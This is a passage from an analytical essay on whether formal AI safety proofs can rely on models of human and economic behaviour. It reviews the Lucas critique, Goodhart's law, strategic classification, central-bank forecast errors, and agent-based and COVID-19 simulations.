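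Lucas thought that economists could hope to forecast people's responses if the government follows a fixed rule that people understand, because both sides then share a view of what is coming. He ruled out forecasting the response to an arbitrary series of unannounced decisions, even with future models. By this reasoning, people are easier to model around an AI system with a stable, published policy than around one whose behavior changes with every update. In Scriven's argument, publication makes people harder to predict because they want to be unpredictable. A firm that is deciding when to buy a machine lacks that motive, since it gains nothing from surprising the government.

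### Parameters that policy should leave alone

The critique helped turn macroeconomists toward models with explicit expectations and "deep" parameters, which describe people's preferences and the available technology, such as how patient households are and how much a machine can produce. If no policy changes these parameters, as modelers hope, they can insert a new rule and calculate how people would respond.

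In a theory of consumption that Lucas used, households spend a fixed share of their permanent income, roughly the steady income they expect over the long run. Suppose the share is 0.9 and the government credibly announces an extra 100 a year for everyone, forever. Households immediately spend 90 more a year. An equation that predicts spending from a weighted average of past incomes treats the first payment mostly as a temporary windfall. With weights chosen for illustration, it predicts only 30 more in the first year and 76 more in the fifth. A model that applies the 0.9 share to recalculated permanent income predicts the full 90 from the first year.

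That model works only if households believe the announcement and the share stays at 0.9 under the new policy. Lucas conceded that it is unclear how to apply the theory at all to policies meant to fool people.

Evidence from the United States suggests that some supposedly deep parameters change. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2007) estimated a model of the US economy in which parameters could drift and people took the drift into account. It found strong evidence of change, both in the central bank's behavior and in how firms and households set prices. The pricing parameters moved together with inflation. This is hard to reconcile with a popular assumption, named after the economist Guillermo Calvo, that a firm has the same chance of changing its price in every period. A shopkeeper who can leave prices alone for a year at 2% inflation can't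 do so at 50%. If inflation changes how often firms reprice, then a policy that changes inflation also changes a parameter that modelers had treated as fixed.

The remedy also has a consistency problem, because it usually assumes that people expect the current rule to last forever, and then the modeler changes it. People who have seen governments revise rules before would expect more revisions and act accordingly. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites work showing that the critique also applies to the remedy, and proposes modeling how policymakers choose as well.

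### Does the critique matter in practice?

Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s used statistical studies to argue that the Lucas critique was a general principle with no relevance for practical modeling, according to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. It also described many studies that used tests of "super exogeneity" to refute the critique for particular relations. Such a test checks whether an estimated relation stays the same when the process behind one of its inputs changes.

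A test can also miss a real effect because it is too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique mattered quantitatively and found that the super exogeneity test could not detect this in small samples. Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, focused a newer test on shifts in average levels because changes that leave the average the same are relatively hard to detect.

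Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, ran a similar experiment but drew a different conclusion. He simulated economies in which people look ahead, and changed the central bank's rule halfway through 60 years of quarterly data. The changes were about as large as those that economists had estimated for the Federal Reserve. He then fitted a model that uses only past values and tested whether its parameters had changed. Although they had changed by construction, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detected the change in a median of 6% of samples across his cases, and in at most 15.8%.

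Rudebusch attributes this mainly to small effects, since the fitted parameters differed little between rules. When he made the simulated economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%. Lindé, in *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, found considerable instability in a similar model, using a different simulated economy and a rule for the growth of the money supply. Rudebusch reasonably objects that simulated economies like Lindé's match real data poorly. However, he also warns that a model that held up through past rule changes may be unsuitable for studying rules outside historical experience.

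Tests on real data are just as divided. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared models on US data from 1966 to 1997. Testing for breaks at known changes in Federal Reserve policy, they found that the forward-looking models designed to avoid the Lucas critique were unstable, while a simple backward-looking model passed. When they let the date of the break vary, the backward-looking model failed too, though less badly. They concluded that no model is strictly unaffected by policy. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a flaw in the usual stability tests, which assume that a model's errors are equally large before and after the policy change. US data became much less volatile in the 1980s, and this hid the shift in the parameters. After correcting for this, they found that the critique mattered in the actual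 US data as well as in simulations.

These results offer some comfort to a central banker planning a modest change, but they are less useful for a proof. A stability test that finds no change does not prove that there was none. In Rudebusch's main simulations, an engineer who had 60 years of data and knew the exact date of the change would have missed it at least 84% of the time, and more than half the time even in the economy that was more sensitive to interest rates. A verifier needs an upper limit on how far the parameters can move under the new rule, and none of these studies provides one.

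### Forecasting a new rule from old surprises

Many decisions are made under existing rules. When a central bank raises interest rates by a quarter of a point, it is usually doing what people expect in those circumstances. Kocherlakota's *Practical Policy Evaluation* models this as a game between a policymaker and a forward-looking private sector. It shows that, under relatively weak conditions, the policymaker can find the best response to the current situation by applying regression methods to past data. The critique therefore doesn't rule out learning from past data as long as the policymaker stays within the existing pattern of behavior.

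*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) uses past data to predict what would happen under a different rule. Its method relies on occasions when the central bank surprised people, either by its current decision or by news about later ones, and doesn't require a full model of preferences.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after an oil shock the old rule would lead to 4% inflation and a 3% interest rate. Past surprises show that raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by half a point. The new rule would set the interest rate equal to inflation. The economist looks for a surprise s that makes the old economy look as if it followed the new rule:

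3 + s = 4 − 0.5s.

The solution is s = 0.67, so inflation and the interest rate are both about 3.67%. A real application needs an equation like this for every future quarter, and the surprises must include news about interest rates in those quarters.

The method gives exact answers under three conditions:

- The economy responds linearly, so a surprise twice as large has twice the effect.
- People care about the rule only because of the path of interest rates they expect from it. They respond to that path in the same way whether it comes from a new rule or from a surprise under the old one.
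- Economists have measured enough different surprises to reproduce what the new rule would do. With only a few, the result is an approximation.

The sellers in Lucas's model of the Phillips curve violate the second condition, because a more erratic policy changes how they interpret every price they see. Linearity is also more plausible for small changes than large ones. The method reduces how much an engineer must assume about people's minds, but the engineer still has to justify the remaining assumptions before using them in a proof.

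### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The Bank had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, national income and interest rates, and hoped to use it to steer the growth of money. The relation broke down in the early 1970s. Attempts at control were one possible cause, and the government's deregulation of the banks in 1971 was another. Yet Ericsson and Irons used British money demand to illustrate their refutation of the Lucas critique.

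The more familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is closer to the psychologist Donald Campbell's law about social statistics than Goodhart's original is. Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) argues that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a school program in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on it.

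Goodhart's law affects the world model in a safety proof, because a relation between two quantities in the model may fail when someone uses one to control the other. Campbell's law affects the safety specification as well. The Texarkana contractors would have satisfied a specification that required test scores to rise, and a correct proof would have guaranteed a result that nobody wanted.

### Applicants who know the criteria

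Neither law says how far people will go. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, analyzed this as a game in which an institution first publishes a rule for accepting people and applicants then change their data at a cost. An applicant with true data x reports the data y that maximizes

f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is the value of the decision that y leads to and c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y. The institution wants its decisions to match what it would have decided from the true data.

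Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 10. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and faking each unit of score subtracts 2, so applicants will fake up to 0.5 units to get in. If the threshold is 10, the lender therefore accepts everyone with a true score of at least 9.5. The lender can correct this by raising the threshold to 10.5, which only applicants with true scores of at least 10 will reach.

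However, the correction also harms qualified applicants. An applicant with a true score of 10.2 deserves the loan but must now spend 0.6 on faking the remaining 0.3. An applicant with the same score who refuses to fake anything is rejected. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) studies this burden on qualified people and shows that it grows as institutions protect their accuracy.

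The lender also has to know how much it costs applicants to fake each unit of their score. The table shows the lowest true score that gets a loan if the actual cost per unit is 1, 2 or 4.

| Cost per unit | Applicants can gain | Threshold of 10.5 admits from | Threshold of 11 admits from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.50 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10.00 | 10.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 10.25 | 10.75 |

If the lender knows only that the cost is between 1 and 4, a threshold of 11 guarantees that no unqualified applicant gets in. But if the cost is actually 4, that threshold also rejects qualified applicants with true scores between 10 and 10.75. If the cost could be as low as 0.1, the threshold would have to rise to 20. On a scale that ends at 15, the lender could keep that guarantee only by rejecting everyone.

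When some people can fake a score more easily than others, errors occur in both directions. With a threshold of 10.5, an applicant who can fake easily gets in with a true score of 9.5, while one who finds it hard needs 10.25. No single threshold corrects both errors. Even when an institution knows how much effort faking takes for each applicant, finding a good rule can be hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where that effort has a certain simple structure and show that the problem is computationally intractable in general.

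When an institution keeps its decision rule secret, applicants can still learn from earlier decisions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), Shao, Xie and Yang study applicants who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, an institution that hides its rule can make several times as many mistakes as one that publishes it, because applicants try to satisfy a rule that no longer applies.

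Field evidence confirms that people respond to published formulas. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studied the poverty score that Colombia used to decide eligibility for social benefits. After local officials received the formula, an unusually large number of households suddenly scored just on the eligible side of the threshold. Officials were partly responsible, since the jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. A model that included only how hard it is for applicants to change their scores would have left out the officials' role.

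Researchers can sometimes measure how hard it is for people to change the behavior a rule relies on. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya in which a smartphone app made decisions about people based on how they used their phones. The researchers estimated how hard it was for people to change different kinds of phone use, and designed decision rules that took this into account. These rules did better than ordinary machine-learning rules when people had a reason to manipulate their behavior.

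Those estimates describe average costs for particular people and phones, which is enough to improve a decision rule but not to prove a limit on cheating. A proof needs a lower bound on the cost of cheating that holds for everyone, including people who get help. Engineers can sometimes justify such a bound for a technical barrier, such as the difficulty of forging a digital signature without the secret key, but it is much harder to justify one for the price of a favor from a local official.

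## How well do macroeconomic models forecast?

Economists have published forecasts of national economies for decades, and anyone can compare them with what happened. The record of these forecasts is a useful test of how far a safety proof could rely on a predictive model of people. The test is easy in one respect, because most forecasts assume that policymakers will keep behaving roughly as before. The Lucas critique therefore applies to them less than to a forecast of what a new rule would do.

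In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, the former Federal Reserve chair Bernanke (2024) describes several kinds of model that central banks use. Large "semi-structural" models loosely combine estimated equations for the main parts of the economy, such as one for how consumer spending responds to income. Vector autoregressions use little or no economic theory. They estimate from past data how a few variables, such as inflation, output and unemployment, respond to their own and each other's earlier values. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models start from individual households and firms that plan ahead under uncertainty, and require everyone's choices to be consistent with each other. No central bank relies on models alone, and judgment sometimes matters more than any model.

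### Average errors and rare misses

A safety proof depends on how often a forecast misses and by how much, but forecasters are usually judged by their average error. Suppose a public fund becomes insolvent if the growth forecast it relies on is wrong by more than 2 percentage points. One forecaster is wrong by 1 point every year. Another is wrong by 0.2 points in 19 years out of 20 and by 6 points in the other year. The second forecaster's average error is about 0.5 points, half that of the first, but the 6-point error makes the fund insolvent.

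Forecasters can express uncertainty as an interval, such as a 90% probability that inflation will be between 1% and 3%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. A verifier can use these intervals in a probabilistic guarantee if coverage is 90% and will stay there. Otherwise, the guarantee is false even when the average error is small.

### Recessions

Loungani (2001) examined economic growth forecasts for many countries from 1989 to 1998 and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, extended the work to 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (11.7%). The table shows how the average private-sector forecast did as each recession approached. The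 last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often a recession followed a forecast of growth.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms | Recessions after a forecast of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 11.4% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 10.9% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 5.8% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 3.0% |

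When forecasts made in April of the year before the one being forecast predicted growth, the chance of a recession was 11.4%, compared with 11.7% overall. Even in October of the forecast year itself, about one in 33 forecasts of growth was wrong because the economy shrank that year.

A forecaster who correctly saw a 12% chance of recession every year would still predict growth every year, because growth is more likely. Missing a recession is therefore not always a mistake. But a verifier can learn very little about the risk of recession from a single number for expected growth.

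When An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the results changed little, so the failures are not limited to missing crises. Forecasters also missed strong booms, and in December of a boom year their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low. To An and colleagues, this suggests that forecasters err mostly because they lack information, and less because they fear making an embarrassing call. They add that models may be unable to generate big swings away from a steady state.

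Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical. Those made in April of the year before a recession missed 147 of the 153 recessions. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a separate count of IMF forecasts since 1988 that includes economies as small as Nauru. The IMF had projected 111 of the downturns by the spring of the year they occurred, fewer than a quarter of the total.

### DSGE models against simple benchmarks

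Early evaluations found that DSGE models' forecasts were about as good as central banks' official ones and sometimes better. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, measured absolute accuracy and found that a standard DSGE model forecast inflation and growth very poorly, and that statistical and judgmental forecasts were equally poor. The earlier results were correct, but they compared the models with forecasts that also had little predictive value.

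The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) shows the same pattern. It compares the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those of three models and a survey of outside forecasters, measuring accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large errors. For inflation one year ahead, the RMSE of a model that used only past inflation was about 20% larger than the Bank's, and that of a vector autoregression was about 10% larger. The Bank's own DSGE model, COMPASS, was about as accurate as the official forecast. At two and three years ahead, no inflation forecast was clearly more accurate than the others. For unemployment, a model that used only past unemployment was more accurate than the Bank's forecasts up to a year ahead.

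The result for COMPASS somewhat overstates how accurately the model would have forecast at the time. Bank staff re-estimated the model at each date using only the data available then, but they tested a version that the Bank adopted in February 2025, after economists had improved its treatment of energy in response to the 2022 price shock.

Combining forecasters doesn't help much either, because their errors aren't independent. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together in only about one in 10,000 cases. But Bernanke found a correlation of 0.97 between the Bank's errors in forecasting inflation a year ahead and those of the average outside forecaster.

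### What happened to a 90% interval

The Bank of England has long shown the uncertainty in its forecasts with "fan charts", whose bands widen into the future. According to *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, the first evaluation of these charts, the inflation forecasts were well calibrated for the current quarter but less well calibrated for a year ahead. The fans widened too quickly, so the Bank overstated its uncertainty in the calm years before 2008. Overstating uncertainty is safer than understating it, but it makes a forecast less useful.

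*Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* adds a test of resolution, which is whether the stated probabilities distinguish one situation from another. Someone who gives inflation a 50% chance of exceeding its target every quarter is perfectly calibrated if it does so half the time, but the forecasts are as uninformative as a vacuous guarantee because they don't show when inflation is more likely to exceed the target.

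High inflation followed from 2021 to 2023. The table gives Bernanke's figures for the RMSE, in percentage points, of one-year-ahead inflation forecasts.

| Central bank | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 | 7 times |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 | 7 times |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 | 13 times |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 | 7 times |
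| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 | 4 times |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 | 6 times |

In 2026 the Bank of England evaluated its central forecasts but not its fan charts, though its error figures allow a rough coverage calculation. In 2015–19 the root-mean-square error for inflation one year ahead was 0.6 percentage points, with almost no bias. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval based on that record extends about 1 point (1.645 × 0.6) on each side of the forecast.

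In 2022–25 the RMSE was 3.7, and inflation was on average 1.9 points higher than forecast. The standard deviation of the errors around that average was therefore

√(3.7² − 1.9²) ≈ 3.2.

If the forecast errors were normally distributed with a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 3.2, about 21% of them would fall between −1 and 1, an interval meant to contain 90%. The real errors were probably not normal, so the 21% is only an estimate, but no plausible correction would bring it near 90%.

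The normal distribution is not the main culprit. A cautious engineer could replace it with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and says that the probability of an error of at least k is at most

(RMSE/k)².

By Chebyshev's inequality, if the RMSE is 0.6, an interval of 6 points on each side of the forecast will contain the outcome at least 99% of the time. In August 2021 the Bank published a forecast for the last quarter of 2022 that was 8.2 points too low, as inflation reached 10.8%. (This forecast was for five quarters ahead, but the RMSE for 2015–19 was also 0.6 at two years.) The inequality is a theorem, but the 99% guarantee was false because the 0.6 came from five quiet years.

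The engineer could instead use the 3.7 from the later period, but Chebyshev's inequality then requires a margin of almost 12 percentage points on each side for 90% coverage. For a forecast of 2%, the guarantee would be that inflation will be between −10% and 14%. A specification that loose would rule out hardly any policy, and hardly any policy could pass a tighter one.

Collecting more data would take a long time. Showing with 95% confidence that an interval fails less than 10% of the time takes 29 independent trials without a failure. Forecasts for overlapping years share the same shocks, so they aren't independent, and 29 trials would take roughly 29 years. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 3,000 years.

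Some later evidence is more favorable to the fan charts. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found them relatively well calibrated for inflation, though less so for growth. It also found that quantile regressions, which estimate the edges of the distribution directly from data such as financial conditions and credit growth, did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. However, a forecast can be well calibrated over a long period and still fail badly for a few years. If ten of 100 quarterly outcomes fall outside a 90% interval, the interval has exactly the right coverage, even if those ten are consecutive and a system acting on the forecast is wrong for two and a half years.

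The harm done by such errors is disputed. Goodhart and Pradhan argue that if the major central banks made policy mistakes in 2021 and 2022, forecasting errors were largely to blame. The Bank of England replies that its errors do not imply that policymakers chose wrongly, given what they knew at the time. The Bank may well be right, but a safety specification about inflation is violated even if policymakers chose reasonably.

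### Forecasts that depend on an "if"

Defenders of these models often say that forecasting is not the models' main purpose. *Central reservations*, a 2026 speech by the central banker Taylor, describes the Bank's central forecasts as "what-if" exercises that take as given the paths of variables such as energy prices, announced government spending and the interest rates that markets expect. A forecast is expected to be wrong if those paths turn out differently.

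The Bank sometimes publishes a forecast based on assumptions that hardly anyone expects to hold. In February 2021 it projected high unemployment because it assumed that the government's furlough scheme, which paid companies to keep workers on, was about to end. Most people expected the government to renew the scheme, and it soon did. Bernanke cites this as a forecast that probably differed from what the Bank's own policymakers thought.

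This defense is stronger for a model used in a safety proof than for a forecast reported in the news. The world model in a safety proof is also conditional, because it doesn't need to predict which action the system will take. The test is therefore whether the macroeconomic forecasts would have been right if their conditions had held.

Gas prices in the third quarter of 2022 were more than four times what the Bank of England's August 2021 forecast had assumed. When Bank staff put the actual energy prices into the model, about half of the 8.2-point error disappeared. But they used an improved version of the model, so the result does not show that the 2021 version would have been right given those prices.

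Other parts of the error were conditional failures. Higher export prices abroad explained almost 1 point under the Bank's usual assumptions, and staff estimate that they added another 2 points because companies passed on costs faster and more fully than usual. In forecasts made two years ahead since mid-2021, inflation was on average nearly 2 points higher than expected. Correcting the assumed paths explains little of this, though it explains most of the errors for output. The defense is therefore fairly strong for output but weak for persistent inflation, where the models were wrong about how workers and companies would react.

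The Economics Observatory suggests that the Bank put too much faith in "anchored expectations", the idea that people would keep expecting low inflation because they had seen it for years. Bank staff also point out that their core models are linear, so they cannot represent people who behave differently once inflation is high.

Even if a model perfectly forecast the economy given conditions such as energy prices, a verifier would still have to account for those conditions. A proof could let energy prices take any value within a range, but the range would have to include a rise of over 600%, because wholesale gas prices rose that much over 2021 and 2022.

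### Surprises that good policy leaves behind

Poor inflation forecasts can also be a sign of successful monetary policy. If a central bank expects inflation to rise above its target, it raises interest rates until it no longer expects that, so the remaining deviations are ones it did not predict. *How useful are estimated DSGE model forecasts for central bankers?* notes that the DSGE model itself implies that inflation deviations should be unpredictable under strong monetary policy. Similarly, traders in an efficient market remove any predictable price change by acting on it.

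According to the paper, a wrong model may also imply that deviations are unpredictable, so the poor forecasts from the "Great Moderation", the calm decades before 2008, are not good evidence for or against a model.

A proof depends on how large the surprises can be, and neither argument limits that. A central bank can make its errors unpredictable without making them small. If a policy could guarantee that inflation stayed between 1% and 3% whatever happened, a verifier would not need a forecast. But the Bank of England raised its interest rate by more than 5 points in under two years and still could not keep inflation below 10%.

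### The next quarter

Short-range forecasts are informative. The Bank's RMSE for annual inflation in the quarter of publication was 0.1 points in 2015–19 and 0.2 in 2022–25. Over the whole decade, its error at this range was less than a third of the error of any of the three models. Short-range forecasts are accurate partly because most of the price changes that make up the annual figure have already happened by then.

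Forecasting one quarter ahead is already harder. Bernanke reports that the RMSE rose from 0.20 points in 2015–19 to 1.23 points between spring 2021 and autumn 2023.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a short time and then checking it again, which would take advantage of this accuracy. This approach suits a system whose actions have short-lived effects, such as one that schedules next week's deliveries, but not one that sets interest rates, because a decision made this quarter affects prices and jobs well beyond the period in which forecasts are accurate.

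Frequent checks can at least reveal that a model has stopped working. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the Bank's errors but argue that the Bank's slow reactions also contributed. When forecasts keep missing in the same direction by growing amounts, forecasters can use the errors to estimate a new trend, but only after several errors have occurred.

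### Scenarios instead of a single forecast

Bernanke concluded that large errors were probably inevitable in those years, but he criticized how the Bank made and used its forecasts. Some key software was out of date, COMPASS had significant shortcomings, and staff tended to adjust the previous forecast slightly instead of asking whether the economy had changed. He recommended rebuilding the models without the assumption that long-term expectations are always anchored. He also recommended dropping the fan charts, because he thought their conceptual foundations were weak, and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast.

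The Bank has since revised how COMPASS treats energy, and it now regularly publishes evaluations of its past errors. The central forecast used to represent the policy committee's best collective judgment, but now a majority of the committee only has to agree that it is a "reasonable baseline". In November, Bailey (2025) announced in *Opening Remarks* that the Bank's quarterly report would include detailed scenarios with illustrative interest-rate responses. The Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) updates those scenarios.

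Scenarios resemble nondeterminism because they come without probabilities. They help a committee judge how well a policy would work if its forecast were wrong. A proof needs a complete list of scenarios, but a central bank publishes only a few that it considers informative. In August 2022 the Bank's central forecast assumed that energy prices would stay high, while an alternative scenario let them fall in line with futures prices. The Bank based its central forecast on futures prices that November, and wholesale energy prices then fell even faster than the market had expected.

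## How well do agent-based and epidemic simulations forecast?

An agent-based model simulates many individual agents, such as households or firms, that follow rules and interact, then adds up the results. Macroeconomic models usually describe a whole population with a few equations. Agent-based models can include people who behave differently once inflation is high, which the Bank of England's linear models cannot. Epidemiologists build similar simulations of people who meet and infect each other.

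### Eight houses in a ring

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced a well-known agent-based model in 1969 to study racial segregation. In a small version made up for illustration, eight households from two groups live in a ring of houses, so the last house is next to the first:

X O X O X O X O

A household is content if at least one of its two next-door neighbors belongs to its own group. At each step, a random discontented X household swaps houses with a random discontented O household, until no such pair is left. At the start everyone is discontented. There are few enough possible runs to work out the odds by hand:

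- With probability 5/8, the ring ends up fully segregated, with four X households in a row and four O households in a row.
- With probability 1/4, one household stays discontented because it has nobody to swap with.
- With probability 1/8, the groups alternate in pairs, and every household has one neighbor from each group.

Full segregation is the most likely result, although everyone would have been content with one neighbor from each group.

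To model a real neighborhood, a researcher would place simulated households where the real ones live, then calibrate the model by adjusting its rules until the results match the data. The researcher would then run the simulation many times with different random numbers and report the average and spread of the results.

Calibration cannot always identify the right rules. Suppose a census finds the ring fully segregated. The households' preferences could have caused this, but so could a landlord who rents half of the houses only to X households. A model of either cause would fit the census, but the two models would predict different effects if the government banned discrimination by landlords. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found the same problem in an epidemic model. Several sets of assumptions produced realistic numbers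 of deaths and intensive-care patients but implied very different numbers of infected and immune people.

Running the model many times can also miss possible outcomes. Twenty runs of the ring have a 7% chance of never producing the paired outcome, and 500 runs have a 61% chance of missing an outcome whose probability is 1 in 1,000. A verifier could check every possible run with eight households, but not with eight million. Even a complete check would cover only what the rules allow, and these rules don't allow a contented household to move for a new job.

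### The Austrian economy, one agent per person

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated the whole Austrian economy, with an agent for each of its almost nine million people and for each company. A simulated quarter has five steps:

1. Firms and households forecast growth and inflation from past values, using a simple formula that they keep re-estimating.
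2. The program draws random shocks to these forecasts and to exports, imports and government spending.
3. Firms seek loans and hire workers, whom they meet in random order.
4. Firms produce goods, and customers choose sellers at random, with better odds for large firms and low prices.
5. The program updates everyone's accounts. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, which can cost its workers and suppliers their income.

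Critics object that agent-based models have so many parameters that a modeler can make them reproduce almost any data. Poledna and colleagues took most of their values directly from official statistics, such as tax records and input–output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others. They also tested the model on its forecasts rather than its fit to past data. They started it from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, averaged 500 runs each time, and forecast up to 12 quarters ahead.

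The table shows their results for gross domestic product (GDP). Positive numbers are the percentage by which a model's error was smaller than the benchmark's. The error-correction model is a vector autoregression that also includes long-run relations between the variables. The simple autoregression uses only past GDP.

| Quarters ahead | Agent-based vs. vector autoregression | Error-correction vs. vector autoregression | Agent-based vs. simple autoregression | DSGE vs. simple autoregression |
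|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.0 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 37.7 | −1.8 | −5.7 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 56.6 | −5.5 | −8.2 |
| 8 | 46.0 | 67.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| 12 | 49.2 | 64.6 | −2.7 | 3.7 |

The 49% improvement at three years was over a weak benchmark, a vector autoregression with about twice the error of the simple autoregression. None of the agent-based model's gains or losses for GDP was statistically significant. Poledna and colleagues claim only that their model can compete with standard ones, which is a fair claim and a new one for an agent-based model. The model's results for individual industries were mixed, and for real estate at three years its error was almost four times that of a vector autoregression.

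The test was also easier than real forecasting because the researchers used final, revised data, including input–output tables that Austria publishes four to five years late. When they also gave the models the actual exports, imports and government spending, the simple autoregression's three-year error fell by half, from 2.89 to 1.44. The agent-based model's error was 12% lower than that, but the difference was again not significant. Knowing actual trade and public spending therefore mattered much more than the choice of model.

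In an example for 2011 to 2013 that used the actual trade and spending figures, 10 of 12 quarterly growth rates fell inside the model's 90% interval. That share is close to 90%, but 12 quarters are far too few to confirm that the interval captures 90% of outcomes.

### Do the agents' rules matter?

Hommes and Poledna, in *Forecasting economic crises* (2026), argue that agent-based models should be most useful in a crisis. Economists usually solve DSGE models by treating the economy as linear near a steady state, which suppresses the feedback loops that produce crises, while a simulation can keep them. This would address An and colleagues' suspicion that standard models cannot generate big swings. However, the Austrian test covered a decade without a deep recession, so it provides little evidence either way.

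The complexity scientist Doyne Farmer has long advocated the approach. He and Duncan Foley wrote in 2009 that useful forecasts might be possible in principle, but that building such a model would be a huge undertaking, like climate modeling (quoted in *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*). Farmer also co-wrote *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), which extends the Austrian model to 38 countries, adds housing markets, calibrates it more systematically and reports smaller errors than the original. In the paper's Austrian example, covering 2015 to 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but every model tested failed to predict investment.

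*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) forecasts Austrian GDP from the same kind of input–output table as the Austrian model of Poledna and colleagues, but with a far simpler simulation in which firms are born, compete and die. The Austrian model takes about 183,000 times as many agent steps, yet its more realistic behavior does not appear to make its GDP forecasts more accurate. The paper concludes that the accuracy comes from the table, not from the rules for how agents behave. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But if the conclusion is right, accurate GDP forecasts are poor evidence that the Austrian model's rules for how people behave are correct.

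### CovidSim and its 940 parameters

COVID-19 was a much larger test. In March 2020, the British government abandoned herd immunity and tried to suppress the virus, partly because of results from CovidSim, a simulation by Imperial College London. CovidSim simulates individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. It has 940 input parameters, though many are irrelevant to COVID-19.

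Researchers later assigned plausible ranges to 19 of the most influential parameters and ran two suppression scenarios 3,000 times each. The inputs varied by about 20% relative to their averages, while the predicted deaths varied by 61% in one scenario and 39% in the other. Three parameters caused half to two thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. One was how long it takes an infected person to become infectious. The other two, how much social distancing reduces contacts and how soon the isolation of cases begins, depend on what people and governments do.

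In the stricter scenario, Imperial originally predicted 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and some low-probability runs reached five or six times Imperial's figure, but the results still clearly underpredicted actual British deaths. The looser scenario came closer but also fit poorly. One reason is that the simulated epidemic started too slowly in both scenarios, and widening the range of the other parameters does not fix that.

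Imperial's main message was that Britain needed to combine several measures and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Neither conclusion depends on accurately predicting the death count, which Imperial did not claim it could do. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that making a model more complex does little to help set policy, because extra parameters that nobody has measured make the predictions more uncertain.

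### The US Forecast Hub

In April 2020, American researchers began collecting COVID-19 forecasts each week, before anyone knew the outcomes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths up to October 2021. The simplest benchmark predicted that deaths would stay at last week's level. The paper's score penalized forecasts for wide intervals and for outcomes that fell outside them.

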